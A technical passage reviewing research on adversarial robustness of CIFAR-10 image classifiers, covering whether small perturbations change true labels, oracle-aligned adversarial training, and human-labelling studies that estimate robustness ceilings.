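These results come from an easy dataset and a very large ε. On a scale of 0 to 255, an ε of 0.4 is 102, almost 13 times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues expected the same conflict to appear on other datasets once networks became robust enough, and cited examples with smaller changes. A perturbation of 16/255 can make a photographed cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is another ImageNet class. Perturbations of 25/255 can reliably mislead people on CIFAR-10, and some defences had already aimed for robustness at 32/255. But none of these examples was at 8/255, so they didn't show a problem with the standard benchmark.

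Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, studied intermediate perturbation sizes. In their view, perturbations of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 are imperceptible and keep the oracle label, those of 32/255 often change it, and at 16/255 some images keep their label while others start to look like another class. They trained ResNet-18 networks with existing methods at 8/255 and 16/255. AWP is a form of TRADES that also perturbs the network's parameters during training, and GAMA is a strong gradient attack.

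| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 81.12% | 48.58% | 15.77% |
| PGD, ε = 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.21% | 26.73% |
| TRADES, ε = 8/255 | 80.53% | 49.42% | 19.27% |
| TRADES, ε = 16/255 | 75.30% | 35.12% | 10.10% |
| AWP, ε = 8/255 | 80.47% | 49.87% | 19.66% |
| AWP, ε = 16/255 | 71.63% | 40.55% | 15.92% |

Doubling ε lowered clean accuracy by 5 to 16 points. For TRADES and AWP, it even lowered accuracy under attack at 16/255, the limit used in training. Addepalli and colleagues attribute this to conflicting labels. They show a frog that looks partly like a deer after a perturbation of 16/255, although its training label is still "frog". Conflicting labels probably explain part of the loss, but training against larger perturbations is also harder, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

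Their remedy, oracle-aligned adversarial training, treats the two kinds of altered image differently. It gradually increases the perturbation limit and trains much like AWP until the limit reaches 12/255. After that, it alternates between two kinds of training step.

One kind uses ordinary gradient attacks, which on a robust network tend to produce images that resemble another class. Instead of demanding the original prediction for such an image, this step sets the target

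α · f(x) + (1 − α) · f(x + δ̂),

where δ̂ is a perturbation at least as large as the final training limit. Suppose the network gives the clean image probabilities of 0.9 for "frog" and 0.1 for "deer", and the strongly perturbed one 0.2 and 0.8. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.725 for "frog" and 0.275 for "deer", so the network may become less certain as the frog becomes more like a deer.

The other kind of step looks for perturbations that fool the network without changing what the image shows. The attack objective favors higher classification loss and penalizes perceptual difference, measured with LPIPS on an averaged copy of the network. Training then requires the network to keep its original prediction on these images.

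On a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, the method matched AWP's clean accuracy (85.32% compared with 85.36%) and raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 56.17% to 58.04%. At 16/255, Addepalli and colleagues mainly used two gradient-free attacks, Square Attack and Ray-S, because they judged that these leave the oracle label unchanged. Accuracy under the two combined rose from 30.87% to 35.31%.

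Removing both special treatments from the ResNet-18 version lowered clean accuracy from 80.24% to 77.16% and raised accuracy under GAMA at 16/255 from 22.73% to 24.93%. Treatments that let the network follow real changes of class should lower accuracy under GAMA, as these did, since GAMA's images are the ones that tend to resemble other classes. But the network's own predictions were used in place of human labels, so the results can't show whether the network changed its answer on the right images.

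Addepalli and colleagues also observed that low-contrast images change their apparent class at a smaller ε than high-contrast ones. Similarly, in the two-pixel example, ε*(x) is 0.05 for the low-contrast image (0.3, 0.2) and 0.4 for the high-contrast image (0.9, 0.1). Addepalli and colleagues' method outperformed AWP by a larger margin on high-contrast images, where more of the attacks leave the true label unchanged.

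### What people see at 8/255

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested the previously unchecked assumption that CIFAR-10 images keep their true labels when perturbed by up to 8/255. They trained a WideResNet-94-16 that reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 perturbed test images that the network had misclassified.

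The team members got about 64% of these images right on average, and GPT-4 got 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four labellers chose the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these (about 280), most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive because they look like clear examples of another class. The other invalid images were too ambiguous to recognise.

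The study used only three people, all of whom knew the dataset and the purpose of the study. Some of the 2,629 images were also difficult before the attack. Average accuracy was 25% lower on the altered versions than on the clean ones, which means people classified between 85% and 89% of the clean ones correctly, depending on whether the drop is relative or in percentage points. The perturbation therefore did not cause every error on the altered images. Still, each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%, which is far more than the difficulty of the originals can explain. The assumption that a perturbation of 8/255 never changes the label is false for at least some CIFAR-10 images.

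On the deceptive images, the network changed its answer and most of the people changed theirs in the same way, so these images are not invariance-based adversarial examples for this network. The benchmark counts the new answer as a mistake although it is arguably correct, so measured robust accuracy is too low for these images. Excessive invariance would appear among the 7,371 images on which the network kept the original label under attack, but nobody checked those. AutoAttack wouldn't be a good way to find such cases, because it searches for changes that alter the network's answer, not people's.

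Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how high robust accuracy could go. If people would get all of the 7,371 other images right, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. A separate estimate came from a formula fitted to the results of many training runs. With N parameters and D training images of ideal quality, the loss under attack is roughly

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48.

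With unlimited parameters and data, the first two terms vanish and a loss of 0.48 remains. Bartoldson and colleagues found that accuracy under attack was close to 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L, where L is the loss, which gives a maximum of about 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which would keep 25,000 of the fastest processors then available running for about 3,000 years.

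The two estimates agree closely, but partly by luck. The formula extrapolates a long way, since the best network reached only 74%. A second formula fitted to the same kind of data leaves a loss of 0.52, which converts in the same way to a ceiling of 87%. The human estimate depends on which images fooled one network, and it includes errors people would have made without any attack. An attack designed to mislead people could presumably push their accuracy lower.

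Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark. Removing the 727 they found raises their network's score to 79.49% and average human accuracy to 96.46%. The network's score could only rise, because they looked for invalid images only among its failures. A fair version of the test would also need to check the images that the network classified "correctly" under attack, and repeat the check for each network, since the attack alters images differently for each one.

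The same mistake can occur in training. Bartoldson and colleagues altered a test image of a horse using the weaker ten-step PGD attack from their training, and the result looked partly like a dog. Training on such an image would teach a network to label it "horse". They suggest removing these images from training too.

### Later human checks

Later evidence that perturbations of 8/255 can change what people see is informal. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture where the audience saw attacked images and a short list of classes, and agreed with the attack's target label. A short list makes agreement easier. The note also replies to a paper that had broken a defence, and its case for that defence is stronger if such attacks don't count as successful. Still, the observation fits the deceptive images that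 Bartoldson and colleagues found.

A perturbation can be visible without changing the true label. For example, people may notice that an image of a frog has been altered and still see a frog. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people correctly identified images with perturbations of 8/255 as altered more than 80% of the time. This contradicts the common description of such changes as imperceptible.

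Checking labels takes little effort if the test is small. For one of their pattern-mask attacks, Zimmerli and colleagues had six people classify 25 images at each difficulty level, and their average accuracy was above 93% at every level. The masks evidently left the objects recognisable, so the networks' errors on these images were genuine.

Other recent work looks for excessive invariance without limiting how much the image changes. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, generated images that differ greatly from the original but that the classifier labels the same way. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, found that even the most robust networks confidently assign far more images to a class than people would. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls it an open question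 whether robustness to small perturbations carries over to large ones.

The roughly 280 deceptive images from Bartoldson and colleagues' trial would allow a more direct test for the standard ℓ∞ ball. If other robust networks classified them, the benchmark would count each answer that matched the original label as a success, but the same answer would be excessively invariant in the judgement of most of the people who labelled the image.
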